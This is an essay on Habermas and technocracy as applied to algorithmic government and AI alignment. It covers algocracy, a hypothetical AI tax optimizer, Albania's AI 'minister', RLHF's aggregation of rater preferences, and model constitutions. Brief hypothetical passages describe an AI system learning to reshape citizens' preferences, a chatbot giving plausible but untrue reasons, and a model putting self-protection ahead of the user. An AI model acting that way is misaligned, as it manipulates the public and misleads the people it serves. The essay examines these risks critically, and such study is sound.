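Turning to rival experts is less reassuring than Habermas suggested. Tobacco companies also hired scientists to contradict official findings, and for years this left the public worse informed. If citizens cannot judge the original advice, a second opinion alone does not enable them to choose between the two. They also need to know who paid for it, what other specialists think of it, and whether the dispute is about facts or goals.

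He returned to technology in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), which is about the genetic selection and modification of embryos. Oraldi counts the book as evidence that Habermas's basic idea of technology had hardly changed since 1968. Habermas argued that a daughter can argue with her parents about her upbringing and reject what they taught her, but has no comparable way to contest their choice if they selected her genes to make her musical. He feared that she might be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life. This worry resembles the one he had about Herman Kahn's forecasts, that people would come to shape others by methods that bypass reasons.

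*The Lure of Technocracy* (2013) used the word again, this time for the European Union. During the debt crisis that began in 2010, governments lent money to Greece and other euro countries on condition that they cut spending and changed their labour and pension laws. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, called the rescue policy *alternativlos*, "without alternative", which expresses Schelsky's idea of objective constraint. Heads of government and finance ministers negotiated the terms, together with the European Commission and the European Central Bank. Greek voters could elect a new government, but it still had to deal with the same lenders.

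Habermas thought that countries sharing a currency needed a common economic policy and that the stronger ones owed the weaker ones solidarity, so he did not want to return these powers to the member states. He objected that European leaders were building the capacity to steer national budgets first and promising democratic control for later. He argued that a technocracy without democratic roots would have little reason to give weight to social justice when investors demanded something else. He called for a stronger European Parliament that would share legislative power equally with the governments.

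The sociologist Wolfgang Streeck, who criticized the same policies and was otherwise sympathetic to Habermas, thought this was unrealistic. He argued that Europeans had no common public debate in which a majority of Germans might be persuaded to pay for Greek pensions, and he preferred to loosen the monetary union so that national parliaments could regain some control. Habermas answered that small states alone would be helpless against global markets. Both accepted that Greek pensions raised a practical question, but they disagreed about which public could discuss it.

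## What changes when a machine takes the expert's place in government?

The adviser in Habermas's essays was always a person. Analysts used computers for calculations, but a village could still invite the hydrologist to a meeting and ask her what she meant. Governments now leave some advice and some decisions to software. It sorts visa applications, flags benefit claims for investigation and forecasts the effects of new laws. The officials who use it often cannot explain a particular result.

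### Danaher and the threat of algocracy

The Irish legal philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), asked whether such systems make public decisions less legitimate. An algorithm is a set of instructions for turning inputs into an output. In an "algocracy", algorithms structure public decisions in ways that limit people's opportunities to take part in and understand them. Danaher's argument, which does not assume that the decisions would be bad, is most interesting when they are good.

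Danaher modelled his argument on the American philosopher David Estlund's treatment of "epistocracy", rule by the people who know best. Estlund argued that even if some political decisions are better than others, and some people are better at finding them, it doesn't follow that these people should rule. Being right does not by itself give anyone authority over others, who may reasonably refuse to accept that person's claim to know better. Danaher put the algorithm in the expert's place and argued that if citizens can neither take part in a decision nor follow how the system reached it, the decision's accuracy gives them no reason of their own to accept it.

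Danaher distinguished hiddenness, which is secrecy about a system, from opacity, which is the difficulty of understanding how it works. He thought opacity was at least as serious. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to search linked personal data for signs of welfare fraud, and did not disclose the model that assigned the risk scores. A court could have ordered it to publish the model, but publication would not help much if the score depended on thousands of interacting variables that no person could follow.

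Danaher considered two responses. A state can resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but then it gives up their benefits, such as finding sick people earlier. Or it can accommodate them by helping people keep up, with better explanations or even by enhancing human minds. He thought neither was likely to work without risking other things that people value.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity harms legitimacy only by leading to violations of people's rights and of the obligations that rulers owe them, as when a claimant loses a benefit and cannot find out what to appeal against. The reply adds that algorithms do not seem to have such obligations, so standards designed for human rulers may not fit them. The first point is a useful correction, but the second matters less in practice because a minister who adopts an algorithm still owes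 the claimant an explanation.

### Questioning a machine

Habermas challenged the technocratic model by asking experts where their values came from. If planners were considering flooding a valley, for example, someone could ask them why their calculations included nothing for its church.

Suppose the planning office instead uses a model trained on a thousand earlier projects, in which officials paid for houses and ignored churches. The model will probably assign the church no value either. Nobody in the office chose that value, and it may not appear in any line of the program. The old political decisions behind the office's figures are now spread through the training data. Neither Habermas nor Danaher discussed this case, but it combines their two complaints.

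Human experts are opaque as well. An experienced doctor may be unable to say why a patient worries her, and people often invent reasons for choices they made on other grounds. The ability to give reasons therefore does not distinguish human experts from machines, especially now that chatbots answer questions fluently. The planning office's system might generate a polite and plausible reason for leaving out the church that does not describe how it produced its recommendation, but a planner might also give a reason that was not the real one.

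The hydrologist and the chatbot differ more in what happens after they answer. If a villager shows the hydrologist that she has overlooked a spring, she can correct her report, and people can hold her to the correction at the next meeting. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) points out that models such as ChatGPT have fixed weights after training and do not learn from their conversations. A chatbot may therefore agree with one villager's correction and repeat the original error to the next. Engineers can store the correction or retrain the model, but then somebody has to decide which villagers' objections warrant a change.

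*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) makes the stronger claim that AI cannot take part in public discourse at all. On this view, law becomes legitimate through an exchange between lawmakers and the community, and a machine's decisions stay outside that exchange. The claim needs narrowing, since AI systems now argue about policy with millions of people. They can supply arguments, sometimes better ones than a tired official, but they cannot resign, lose a reputation or answer to a court for what they recommended. If nobody in the ministry is prepared to defend the recommendation as their own, the villagers can discuss it with the machine, but nobody has to justify it to them.

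Habermas later hoped that citizens who distrusted the official experts could find rival ones. This becomes harder if the ministry, the opposition and the protest group all consult the same few models, because the advice they get is then hardly independent.

### Innerarity's impossibility argument

In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* (2023), the Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity argues that some political tasks are beyond AI, however far it develops, because of the kind of knowledge they require. He thinks that people who fear government by machine and people who hope for it both wrongly assume that it needs only better data and faster computers.

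Innerarity's case has two main parts, ambiguity and contingency. Algorithms, he says, need problems that someone has already defined, but politics often consists of disagreement about what the problem is. If a city's trains are crowded, the problem may be too few trains, offices that all open at nine, or rents that push workers to the outskirts. Innerarity connects this with the "frame problem", which the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. It concerns how a machine can tell what is relevant to a situation without checking everything it knows. Contingency means that things could always be otherwise. For Innerarity, a question is political when it is still unclear what to do after people have gathered the evidence, consulted the experts and run the calculations.

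A government could hand such decisions to a machine, but he calls this "impossible" because the government would then decide worse or less legitimately. This thesis is weaker than the title suggests, and it is an open question whether the losses he predicts would still occur with the systems of 2026.

Innerarity's argument about ambiguity is now outdated. He describes algorithms as following "if… then" rules and reducing everything to 0 or 1, and he contrasts a child who can recognise a cat from two pictures with a machine that needs an enormous number. Current models can often learn a new category from a few examples, though only after training on vast amounts of other material. Their binary hardware does not stop them from handling ambiguous language. Someone who gives one of them the complaint about crowded trains will probably get a list of possible causes that includes the offices and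 the rents, and a question about which of them the city can influence. This is not yet good political judgement, but it is something Innerarity said the technology by its nature could not do.

A better version of his argument concerns how anyone would know that the machine's judgement was good. Developers can show that a model has improved at mathematics because someone can check the answers. No one can check in the same way whether crowded trains are really a housing problem. People test such a description by acting on it, hearing who objects and revising it. Innerarity reasonably describes elections, criticism and free debate as protections against error. A more capable model could contribute to that process, but its scores on other tasks are not evidence that it could replace the process.

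The argument from contingency holds up better still, but it makes Innerarity's thesis normative, although he had promised a limit that was "less normative than epistemological". When the evidence leaves two options open, a machine can pick one as easily as a minister can, but it lacks the authorisation to pick for everybody. Innerarity himself says that democracy owes its legitimacy to popular authorisation and not to the quality of its decisions. His picture of a choice that remains after all the analysis also resembles Lübbe's, except that Innerarity wants citizens to keep arguing about that choice, as Habermas did.

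### A tax system that optimizes itself

Innerarity's examples are general, but Mökander and Schroeder (2024) consider a specific policy goal in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*. They imagine a country that has agreed to reduce economic inequality and uses AI to find out how. They do not recommend this, and they consider such agreement very unlikely. They assume it to see what would still be troubling if the system worked.

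They treat AI in government as the latest stage of Weber's rationalization. A state can use AI to automate a task, such as checking tax returns against existing rules, or to optimize the rules themselves. Their subject is the second use. The system they imagine uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for each and gradually favours the actions that score well. It changes taxes, tracks how people respond and changes them again, balancing new experiments against measures that have already worked.

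Politicians have to make three choices before it can start:

- **The goal.** The system needs a formula, such as a measure of inequality in income, in wealth or in both.
- **The levers.** It may control what the state taxes, the rates, the exemptions and the credits, or only some of these.
- **The data.** It needs detailed records of how individuals' income, wealth and behaviour change over time, because averages would not show who responded to what.

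Choosing the system's goal is difficult. Suppose the goal is to minimise the Gini coefficient of income, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has all of it. In a country of two households with incomes of 20,000 and 80,000 euros, the coefficient is 0.3. If a disastrous tax leaves each household with 15,000, it falls to 0, a perfect score, even though both are poorer. Mökander and Schroeder therefore suggest adding a constraint, such as the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. This would rule out the tax, because it takes 5,000 euros from the poorer household. But Rawls's principle is itself a contested view of justice, and the system cannot decide whether to adopt it.

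The choice between income and wealth is just as political. A retired cleaner with a small pension may own a flat in a city where property prices have risen sharply. A formula based on income counts her as poor, while one based on wealth may count her as rich.

Even with a well-chosen goal, the authors see three tensions. First, the system promotes equality at the expense of values outside its formula, such as people's freedom to use what they earn. Second, it changes what paying tax means. Someone who pays because she thinks she owes something to her fellow citizens becomes a source of revenue whose reactions the system has learned to predict. Third, because attitudes affect whether people comply, influencing those attitudes can help the system meet its goal. Voters sometimes oppose taxes that would benefit them, and if the system can change their preferences, it doesn't have to persuade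 them.

This last tension undermines the experiment's starting assumption that citizens would choose the end and the machine would find the means. If the machine also learns to shape what citizens want, Mökander and Schroeder conclude, it shapes the ends as well. Habermas described the same step in 1963, in his account of a society that regulates itself by adjusting its members' values.

Parts of the idea already exist in research. In *The AI Economist*, computer scientists trained simulated taxpayers and a simulated government to adapt to each other, and found tax policies that produced higher welfare in the simulation than standard ones. That work only informs policy, whereas the imagined system would immediately apply each new policy to real people. It would also need all financial transactions to be digital and linked in one national database, which even Sweden does not have.

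### Goals in the open

Mökander and Schroeder also find a democratic advantage in optimization. Software cannot optimize for "fairness" until somebody defines it, so politicians have to state their goals precisely, and citizens can then dispute those goals. Few people understand the tax code, but most can discuss whether a country should aim for equal incomes or equal opportunities.

Habermas complained that technocrats left their values unstated, but here the law would have to state them in a formula, which counts against a simple charge of technocracy. A finance minister who now announces a "balanced package" can let every group believe it has gained. If the goal were published, a journalist could ask why the formula ignored inherited wealth.

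But a formula states a goal without giving reasons for it, as did the weights in the table that compared a dam with dykes. It also favours goals that officials can measure. Mökander and Schroeder note that governments have better records of how much money people have than of what they can do with it, so the system may lean towards equal incomes even where citizens care more about equal opportunities. And even if citizens know the goal and approve the formula, they might be unable to find out why the system chose a particular means, such as raising the tax on vans.

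Chance and official discretion soften existing laws, as when a tax inspector overlooks a pensioner's late return. The paper argues that if a machine applied every rule exactly, people might find that they had never been comfortable with the rules. They could then debate and change them, which would be a gain, but pensioners who filed late would be fined until the rules changed.

Better engineering would not remove these tensions. Developers can repair systems that fail. For example, facial analysis software that misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women improved quickly after researchers published the error rates. But the tax system in the experiment troubles Mökander and Schroeder because it works "too well", and auditing it for accuracy would make it a more effective instrument of the same kind.

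### Sætra's defence and the replies

The Norwegian political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra made the case for machine government in *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Political problems involve vast amounts of data, long chains of consequences and trade-offs between the present and the future, and AI has sometimes done better than people under these conditions. Sætra supposes that AI will one day form policy better than politicians do, and asks whether there would still be good political reasons to refuse it.

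He examines objections about participation, legitimacy, machines' lack of morality, transparency and accountability. He concludes that none of them defeats the proposal if people keep control over society's direction and fundamental goals, can check the system, and have a backup in case it fails. He thinks participation might improve, since citizens could concentrate on the goals.

Mökander and Schroeder report a further argument for this defence. The philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that automation serves freedom and equality because it makes people less dependent on the whims of individual officials. Someone who needs a permit, for example, no longer has to please the clerk. Also, if its designers had programmed it to, a system for reducing harm from alcohol would give the lonely fifty-year-old in Sager's Swiss study as much weight as the young addict.

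Sætra's proposal is less technocratic than its title suggests. People choose the goals and an expert system finds the means, which is Weber's division of labour with a machine in the official's place. Habermas's objection to the decisionistic model therefore applies to it. A machine given "more electricity" as its fundamental goal would have built the high dam very efficiently, without anyone considering the low one.

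A defender can answer that the machine might prompt citizens with questions. It could show them what they would have to give up to reach their goal, suggest other ways to describe that goal, and let them reconsider. This is a good answer, but it abandons the proposal, because citizens would then be discussing means as well as goals, with the machine as a well-informed assistant. That arrangement is close to Habermas's pragmatistic model.

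The backup would also be hard to maintain. If software drafted every budget for twenty years, few officials would still know how to draft one, and parliament would find it hard to tell a malfunction from a sensible but unwelcome proposal. The control that Sætra's conclusion depends on would require people who kept practising the work the software had taken over, and a finance ministry under pressure to save money would be tempted to dismiss them.

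### How citizens judge it

Political scientists have begun to study whether people would accept such a government. Eri Bertsou and Alina Zenklusen compare AI with human experts in "Democracy and Technocracy in the Age of AI", a chapter of a forthcoming handbook. According to the handbook's introduction, *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar et al., 2026), both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but AI makes those decisions harder to understand, to question and to hold anyone accountable for. The chapter examines how this affects citizens' views of AI in public services.

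Many citizens like the idea of expert rule. König (2023) cites 2008 survey data in which the share of people with a favourable view of it ranged from 20 to 90 per cent across the European Union and exceeded half in 19 of 27 countries. But Bertsou's later work finds that people want experts to design and carry out policies, not to make the decisions. Bertsou's *Technocratic attitudes in Europe and the US* finds that support for technocracy was stable and significant during the COVID-19 pandemic, so it is more than a passing irritation with politicians.

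People are more reserved about machines. In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich (2020) ran an online experiment in which 572 people read about decisions made by EU politicians alone, by AI alone or by both together. They judged three aspects of legitimacy: whether citizens' wishes counted, whether the process was sound and whether the results would be good. They considered politicians alone the most democratic. They rated the combination as highly as politicians alone on process and results, but tended to see AI alone as illegitimate. König also found overall scepticism in a survey of Germans about using AI in administration, to aid politicians and to replace them.

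Greater familiarity with AI has not made people more willing to let it make decisions. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland before the release of ChatGPT and 1,488 after it. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in the decisions described rose from 23 to 30 per cent, and the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18 to 26 per cent. Chatbots may not have caused the change, since much else happened between the surveys.

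What people want from an algorithm depends on what they have to give up for it. In Finland, 842 senior administrators and 3,245 citizens judged algorithms in child protection, and both transparency and human discretion made the decisions seem more legitimate. German researchers had people choose between hypothetical systems for policing and health care that differed in several features at once. In two studies with more than 3,000 participants, people gave up transparency, and a say for those affected, in return for small gains in effectiveness. Preferences also depend on who would decide in place of the AI. In another such experiment, members of racial minorities preferred an official from a minority to AI, but had no clear preference between AI and an official from outside their group.

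The German result is awkward for both Danaher and Habermas, because people readily traded away what both consider essential to legitimacy. Habermas could call this technocratic consciousness, since the respondents treated policing as a service that either works or does not. But if he takes support for participation as confirming his theory and indifference to it as showing only that people are deceived, no survey could count against him. A fairer reading is that these experiments record first reactions to short descriptions. They measure whether people find a decision acceptable, while Habermas asked whether people would still find it acceptable after hearing the objections.

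### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included an AI "minister" for public procurement, called Diella. Since January Diella had been a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helped people obtain official documents. A state agency, the National Agency for Information Society, had developed it with Microsoft. Rama said that decisions on public tenders would move from the ministries to Diella step by step, and that tenders would become completely free of corruption. Corruption is a serious problem in Albania, which hopes to join the European Union.

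The virtual minister's legal status was more modest, since the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting it up and running it. Later that month the government showed parliament a video in which an avatar in traditional dress read a speech, while opposition members protested that the constitution requires ministers to be human citizens. The documented achievements belonged to the portal assistant, which had issued some 36,600 digital documents, according to official figures. In his announcement, Rama did not explain which procurement decisions the software would make or how officials would check them. In October he promised 83 more assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament.

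Procurement software can check whether a bid is complete, or detect that three supposedly competing firms keep taking turns to win. But a corrupt official can still write the specification so that only his cousin's company meets it, and the software will then award that company the contract without anyone interfering with the scoring. The software also cannot settle whether the town needs a road or a clinic, or how many local jobs would justify a higher price. These are practical questions that somebody answers before the bids arrive.

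In December 2025 Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors had the director of the agency that built Diella, along with her deputy, placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The investigation concerned people's conduct, not the software's, but it showed that calling Diella a "minister" had explained little about who held power. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues studied 31 texts by prominent commentators on technology and found that public talk about AI often credits the machine with agency and hides the people who develop it. The Albanian government went further by giving the machine a title. The people who define Diella's criteria, supply its data and maintain it still hold the power that the title suggests Diella has.

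### Who designs the state's systems?

In *The Infrastructural Transformation of the Public*, Diez and Beer (2026) turn to the machine's builders, reading Habermas together with Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir. The American company's software lets governments combine information, identify patterns and coordinate their agencies. Karp went to Frankfurt in 1992 to study with Habermas, who declined in August 2000 to continue as his adviser. Karp took his doctorate there in 2002, according to Gurr in *Alex Karp, Palantir and „Dual Use“ in the Humanities*. A week after Habermas's death, Karp published a tribute in *Politico*. Diez and Beer read it as a disavowal because it treated Habermas's universalism as noble but premature.

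They are more interested in what Palantir builds than in this quarrel. They argue that democratic theorists have studied the conditions under which citizens communicate and neglected those under which states act. Meanwhile, private firms have designed the systems officials use to see problems and respond to them, with objectives that no public authorised. Habermas's first book dealt with the ownership of newspapers and coffee houses, but in *The Theory of Communicative Action* and *Between Facts and Norms* he moved on to speech and legal procedure. The criticism fits those two works better than the essays he wrote in between, which were largely about how the state plans and decides.

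A welfare office illustrates their point, though the example is not theirs. Its case-management software might give every claimant a risk score but have no place for the caseworker to record why a claimant missed an appointment. The caseworker can still listen to the explanation, but the next official will see only the score and the missed appointment. Whether the claimant's reasons should count is a practical question. A software designer has answered it, probably without noticing, and the ministry then buys that answer as part of a technical product.

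Some critics see the danger in the firms' politics. Pfeffer, Pfeffer and Nemitz (2026), in *The Open Future and its Enemies*, use "algocracy" for an alliance of very rich companies with very powerful states, and quote Habermas's warning of November 2025 that the United States was moving towards an authoritarian, "technocratically administered" order. Laruelle, in *When the State Becomes Software*, argues in effect that the problem would be the same even if Palantir's views were impeccably liberal, because its systems would work the same way whoever won an election. Laruelle's argument is more useful because it identifies a problem that would remain even if a change of management resolved the complaint about the firms' politics.

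*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that people who begin by asking whether such a system is fair have already accepted the power of whoever runs it. Its example is GOV.UK Chat, a trial in which the British government used OpenAI's technology to answer questions about public services. The chatbot would put a company between citizens and their government. One can measure whether it answers everyone equally well, but no measurement of its answers can show whether a company should have that position.

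Public ownership only partly solves the problem. Diez and Beer argue that a state can own its systems and still keep their design opaque or impossible to contest. The Albanian agency was itself a public body. Diez and Beer propose first deciding what citizens and officials should be able to do, such as challenge a decision or change a rule, and then designing the software to allow it. For the welfare office, that could mean giving claimants a field for their explanation, requiring the next official to read it, and giving claimants a way to demand a change if the field is too small.

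## Does alignment treat values as inputs to a technical problem?

Whoever designs a welfare office's software decides which of a claimant's reasons the next official will see. Companies that build chatbots make decisions like this on a far larger scale, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics, and the model has to give some answer. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) names two aims of alignment, which are matching AI systems to human values and keeping them open to human control. It adds that most technical discussion focuses on one person with one machine. Finding out what one person values can look like a measurement problem, but millions of people who disagree with one another use the same chatbot, and measuring their disagreement does not show what the model should do about it.

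### From comparisons to a reward

A language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself make it helpful or honest. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her mother, who has early dementia, into a care home. One answer advises her to start visiting homes, and another advises her to hire help so that her mother can stay in her own flat. The developers show both answers to raters, who each pick the one they think is better. Another AI model, guided by written principles, can compare the answers instead.

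Next, the developers fit a reward model, a separate network that reads an answer and gives it a score, r. They assume that the chance of a rater preferring A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the scores are equal, the chance that a rater prefers A is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's score rises above B's. If 60 per cent of the raters prefer A, the fitted gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

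The formula comes from rational choice theory. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a model of a "noisily rational" person, who usually picks the option she values most but sometimes makes a mistake. When developers apply the formula to many people, they treat disagreement between them as if it were one person's mistakes. If 60 raters are certain of A and 40 are certain of B, the gap between A and B is 0.41, and it is also 0.41 if all 100 are unsure and lean slightly towards A.

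Finally, the developers train the language model to write answers that score well. A model that pursued the score alone might drift into strange text that happens to please the reward model, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. The model then maximises

average reward − penalty weight × distance from the starting model

where the distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With two answers, the best solution is simple:

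odds of A after training = odds of A before training × exp(reward gap / penalty weight)

Suppose the two answers are equally likely at the start and the penalty weight is 0.1. Dividing the gap by 0.1 multiplies it by ten, so the raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1. The trained model therefore gives answer A about 98 per cent of the time.

### What becomes of the minority

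Forty per cent of the raters thought the mother should stay at home, but a user will get that advice about once in sixty conversations. Other settings give other results:

| Share of A before training | Penalty weight | Share of A after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | No penalty | 100% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 98% |
| 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 94% |
| 20% | 1 | 27% |

Real training is messier, since a model can write countless different answers and developers stop before it reaches the exact optimum. But a small majority among raters can still lead the model to give the majority's answer almost every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) starts from the case without a penalty, in which the minority's answer disappears altogether. It proposes "preference matching", which replaces the usual penalty with one that makes the model give each answer as often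 as the reward model predicts people would choose it. The last row of the table shows why strengthening the usual penalty doesn't achieve this: it pulls the model towards the answers it gave before this training, regardless of what the raters preferred.

Preference matching is meant for questions without a single correct answer. It preserves the minority view's share of the answers, but it is an odd way to give advice, because two daughters with the same question could get opposite advice by chance. In work on "pluralistic alignment", which tries to make AI serve people with different values, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished in 2024 between models that reproduce the spread of opinion, models that a user can steer towards a particular outlook, and models that set out the range of reasonable answers. The last kind would give the daughter both options with the case for each, though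 someone would still have to decide which answers count as reasonable.

When raters compare more than two answers, pooling their rankings can produce a winner that most of them rank below another answer. Tan and colleagues report a proof that RLHF with many raters amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which an answer earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Suppose a third answer, C, is that the mother should move in with her daughter, and that 60 per cent of raters rank the answers A, B, C while the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. On average, A earns 1.2 points per rater and B earns 1.4. B wins although most raters prefer A to B, and it would lose if C were not in the comparison. A voting rule needs a justification, as the weights for the dam and the dykes do, but developers adopt this one by choosing a formula for fitting scores.

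### What becomes of the reasons

One rater chose to keep the mother at home because she had worked in a care home with too few staff at night. A second made the same choice, believing that children owe this to their parents. A third preferred the care home because his father had once left the gas on. If the three had talked, they might have agreed that a good answer should first ask about night staffing and cooker safety. But the rating form records only A or B, so the gap is 0.41 regardless of their reasons.

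A reward model can learn something about reasons. From many thousands of comparisons, it may learn that raters like answers that mention the mother's own wishes, but it may also learn that they like long or flattering answers. The data do not distinguish considerations that raters would defend from weaknesses they would be embarrassed to discover, because that takes a conversation with them about why they chose as they did.

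Tan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept, since it records only that one option is better than another. People form preferences from "thick" concepts, such as dignity or helpfulness, which both describe and evaluate. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person judges the options by each value separately, trades the values off where she is willing to, and then chooses. Some pairs of options would stay unranked, because people sometimes have no answer to how much independence a given gain in safety is worth. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), a technical paper that cites Habermas, instead draws on people's answers about which values should guide a model in a given situation.

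Raters also have less influence than the word "preference" suggests. Tan and colleagues point out that developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, or how well it follows the user's instructions, not what they would like for themselves. The raters are applying someone else's standard, so whoever writes the instruction sheet settles much of the practical question.

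### Any goal with any intelligence

RLHF is only one technique, and its faults may be temporary. Some of the field's broader ideas about goals resemble Habermas's three models more closely. Habermas did not write about these ideas, and the people who developed them were not responding to him, so each parallel needs testing.

The "orthogonality thesis", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A machine could be brilliant at physics, finance and persuasion and use those skills to make as many paper clips as possible. Intelligence in this sense is skill at finding means, and it doesn't supply the goal. Such a machine seems similar to Weber's official, who can work out how to carry out any order but not which order to prefer.

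Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, finds the same view of reason in the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. For Hume, a person can be fully informed, reason well about means, and still want to harm others or himself. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant hold that people can also use reason to judge goals. On their view, someone who neglects his health and friends to count blades of grass is making a mistake, however efficiently he counts.

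The parallel between Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and decisionism fails because the thesis is about which minds could exist, while decisionism is about what people can justify to one another. A swindler may understand every argument against fraud and remain unmoved, but that does not make the arguments bad. Habermas could accept that a machine might be equally unmoved. The thesis also gives people a reason to discuss goals carefully, since they cannot count on an intelligent machine to correct a bad goal.

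Alignment becomes decisionist with a further claim, which Gabriel calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can first solve the technical problem and then "load" whatever values people choose. Anyone who believes this can postpone the choice of values and leave it to someone else.

Gabriel doubts that the two parts separate neatly. Because reinforcement learning maximises total reward, it has the same structure as utilitarianism, the theory that the right act produces the most happiness overall. Rights are harder to fit in, because a right forbids some acts however much good they would do. Suppose a hospital rewards a scheduling system for the total hours of pain it relieves. The system may neglect one difficult patient to treat five easy ones, and a rule that no patient may be abandoned is hard to express in hours of pain relieved. Choosing this method therefore favours one moral theory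 before anyone has debated it, much as the bus engineers' use of cost per passenger had already excluded people in wheelchairs.

Developers can now write such a rule in plain English and train a model on it, which was hardly possible in 2020. Gabriel's remark that most artificial agents could not handle the concept of a reason is also dated. His main point holds up better, because if training still ends in a single score, following the rule is traded off against everything else the score rewards.

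He also considers letting a machine learn morality from examples so that nobody has to specify it. Somebody must still choose the examples. If the machine copies a moral expert, people have to agree on who the expert is. If it learns from everyone's behaviour, they have to decide whether to include people who are cruel or who have been given so little that they have stopped hoping for more.

### What people would want if they knew more

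In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who helped to found the field, proposed avoiding this choice by having a very powerful AI act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had developed further together, and would act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky wanted to keep programmers from imposing their own morality on the future. An AI built in 1800 to enforce the values of its day, for example, might have preserved slavery.

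This scheme fits the technocratic model because it treats what people should want as something for a machine to find out. A villager who objects to a dam could be told that she would support it if she understood the matter better. Schelsky's politicians still had to win people's assent to necessary measures, whereas here the calculation supplies that assent.

Unlike Schelsky, who derived goals from circumstances, Yudkowsky derives them from people's own wishes. He also imagines that people would grow and learn together, which is close to what Habermas expected from discussion. His proposal is better described as discussion by proxy, because the villager cannot refuse the conclusion or point out a consideration that the machine missed. Gabriel notes that replacing actual preferences with informed ones requires a corrective filter, whose design is open to dispute. People could disagree, for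 example, about whether knowing more includes knowing what it is like to lose a village.

A defender could borrow Luhmann's argument about the 10,000 residents. Eight billion people cannot hold a discussion, and people not yet born cannot join one, so somebody has to estimate what they would say, as in ordinary government. But an estimate is much less troubling if the people concerned can overrule it later, and they might not be able to if a machine is powerful enough to carry out humanity's improved wishes.

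Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, stay closer to what people think. They want powerful institutions and AI systems to follow the "will of humanity", which they picture as a huge table with a row for each person's considered preferences among possible futures. They would fill it in partly with online discussion tools. But they adopt Thomas Hobbes's definition of will as the last appetite a person has before acting, and a person can deliberate in that sense alone. They considered counting only judgements that came out of collective deliberation, but decided that this definition was too narrow to start from.

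The table also can't produce a decision until someone chooses a rule for combining the rows. Konya and colleagues acknowledge this and don't choose one. Whoever does would have to decide, among other things, whether a mild wish shared by many people outweighs a desperate need of a few.

### Constitutions that give reasons

Some AI companies now state a model's goals in prose. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution for them, a long document that describes the character and priorities it wants them to have and explains most of what it asks for. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, first published its Model Spec in 2024. It ranks instructions from the company, developers who build on its models, and users, and includes explanations and worked examples. Both companies use these texts in training, so a reason given in them can affect a model's answers to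 questions that no rater ever saw.

This resembles the pragmatistic model in that technical knowledge changes the goals. Anthropic discusses a seemingly cautious rule that a model should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to feelings. A model trained to follow this rule even when it does not help the user might learn more generally that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to. Engineers' knowledge of training is then a reason to reword the goal, as Dewey would have expected. A model that has learned the reason for a rule may also recognise a case the rule does not fit, as a ward sister does when she lets a dying patient's husband stay after visiting hours end at six.

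The process resembles Habermas's model but does not give the public the role that the model requires. Company staff write the constitutions and decide which objections to accept, even when they have asked outsiders for comments. A closer precedent is the exchange between the US Air Force officer and the project director in Krauch's study, where no one else was present. Publishing a constitution still has some value, because users can read it, quote it and complain if they think the company has broken it, whereas they could never have seen a rater's instruction sheet.

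Training a model on a reason also differs from giving a reason to a person. When a citizen accepts a reason, her agreement carries weight because she could have refused. Training adjusts a model until its behaviour fits the text. If the model then endorses the constitution, the endorsement is largely a product of the training, and Anthropic concedes in the document that it is not strong evidence of having got things right. Habermas made the same distinction in 1963 between people who change their values for a reason and a system that readjusts them.

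### Agreed standards in place of preferences

Tan and colleagues come closest to Habermas among the field's own critics. They consider expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, a theory of instrumental rationality and not of value rationality, a distinction they credit to Weber. Habermas had made the same criticism of decision theory.

They would align each AI system with standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should act as a good assistant would, recognising that some choices are hard, not pretending to know which option is best, and helping the person decide for herself. By that standard, both answers the raters compared were mediocre. The daughter needed to know what each option would involve, and perhaps to be asked what her mother wanted.

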